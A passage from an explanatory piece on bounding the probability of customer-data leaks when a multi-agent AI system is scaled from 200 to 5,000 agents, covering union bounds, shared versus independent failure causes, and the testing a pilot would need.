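3. The 5,000 agents form 25 groups of 200, so the probability of at least one leak is at most 25 × 0.01 = 0.25. This holds even if a shared flaw makes the groups fail together.

The company therefore cannot claim that the risk stays at 0.01, but it can make a stronger claim about a mass failure. All 900 test days included at least one team, so the bound for a given team is 3/900, or 0.0033. The probability that more than half of the teams leak data on the same day is then below 0.007.

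Clean results at three sizes do not establish the ground for stability. If the true probability with 200 agents is 0.01, the highest value that the tests allow, the risk with 5,000 agents depends on what causes the leaks:

| Cause of leaks | 200 agents | 5,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| One cause shared by all agents | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Independent causes within each team | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Independent causes for each pair of agents in the system | 0.01 | above 0.99 |

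Closed teams should rule out the last case, unless the agents affect one another in some other way. For example, all the teams might use one customer database that returns the wrong records under heavy load. Engineers can check for this without running 5,000 agents by sending the database as many requests as 5,000 agents would make.

A pilot with 1,000 agents would test the claim more directly. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes such progressive testing, from controlled simulations to monitored pilots, in its account of the Gradient Institute's work. The claim implies a daily leak probability of at most 0.05 with 1,000 agents. If that were true, the probability of leaks on seven or more of 60 independent days would be at most 0.03, so the engineers should doubt the claim if they saw that many. Sixty such days with no leaks would support the 0.05 bound for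 1,000 agents without assuming anything about closed teams.

To lower the bound for 5,000 agents from 0.25 to 0.01, the engineers would need about 7,500 clean days with 200 agents or 300 clean days with all 5,000. Both options take 1.5 million agent-days of testing, but the company can run the smaller tests before it builds the full system.
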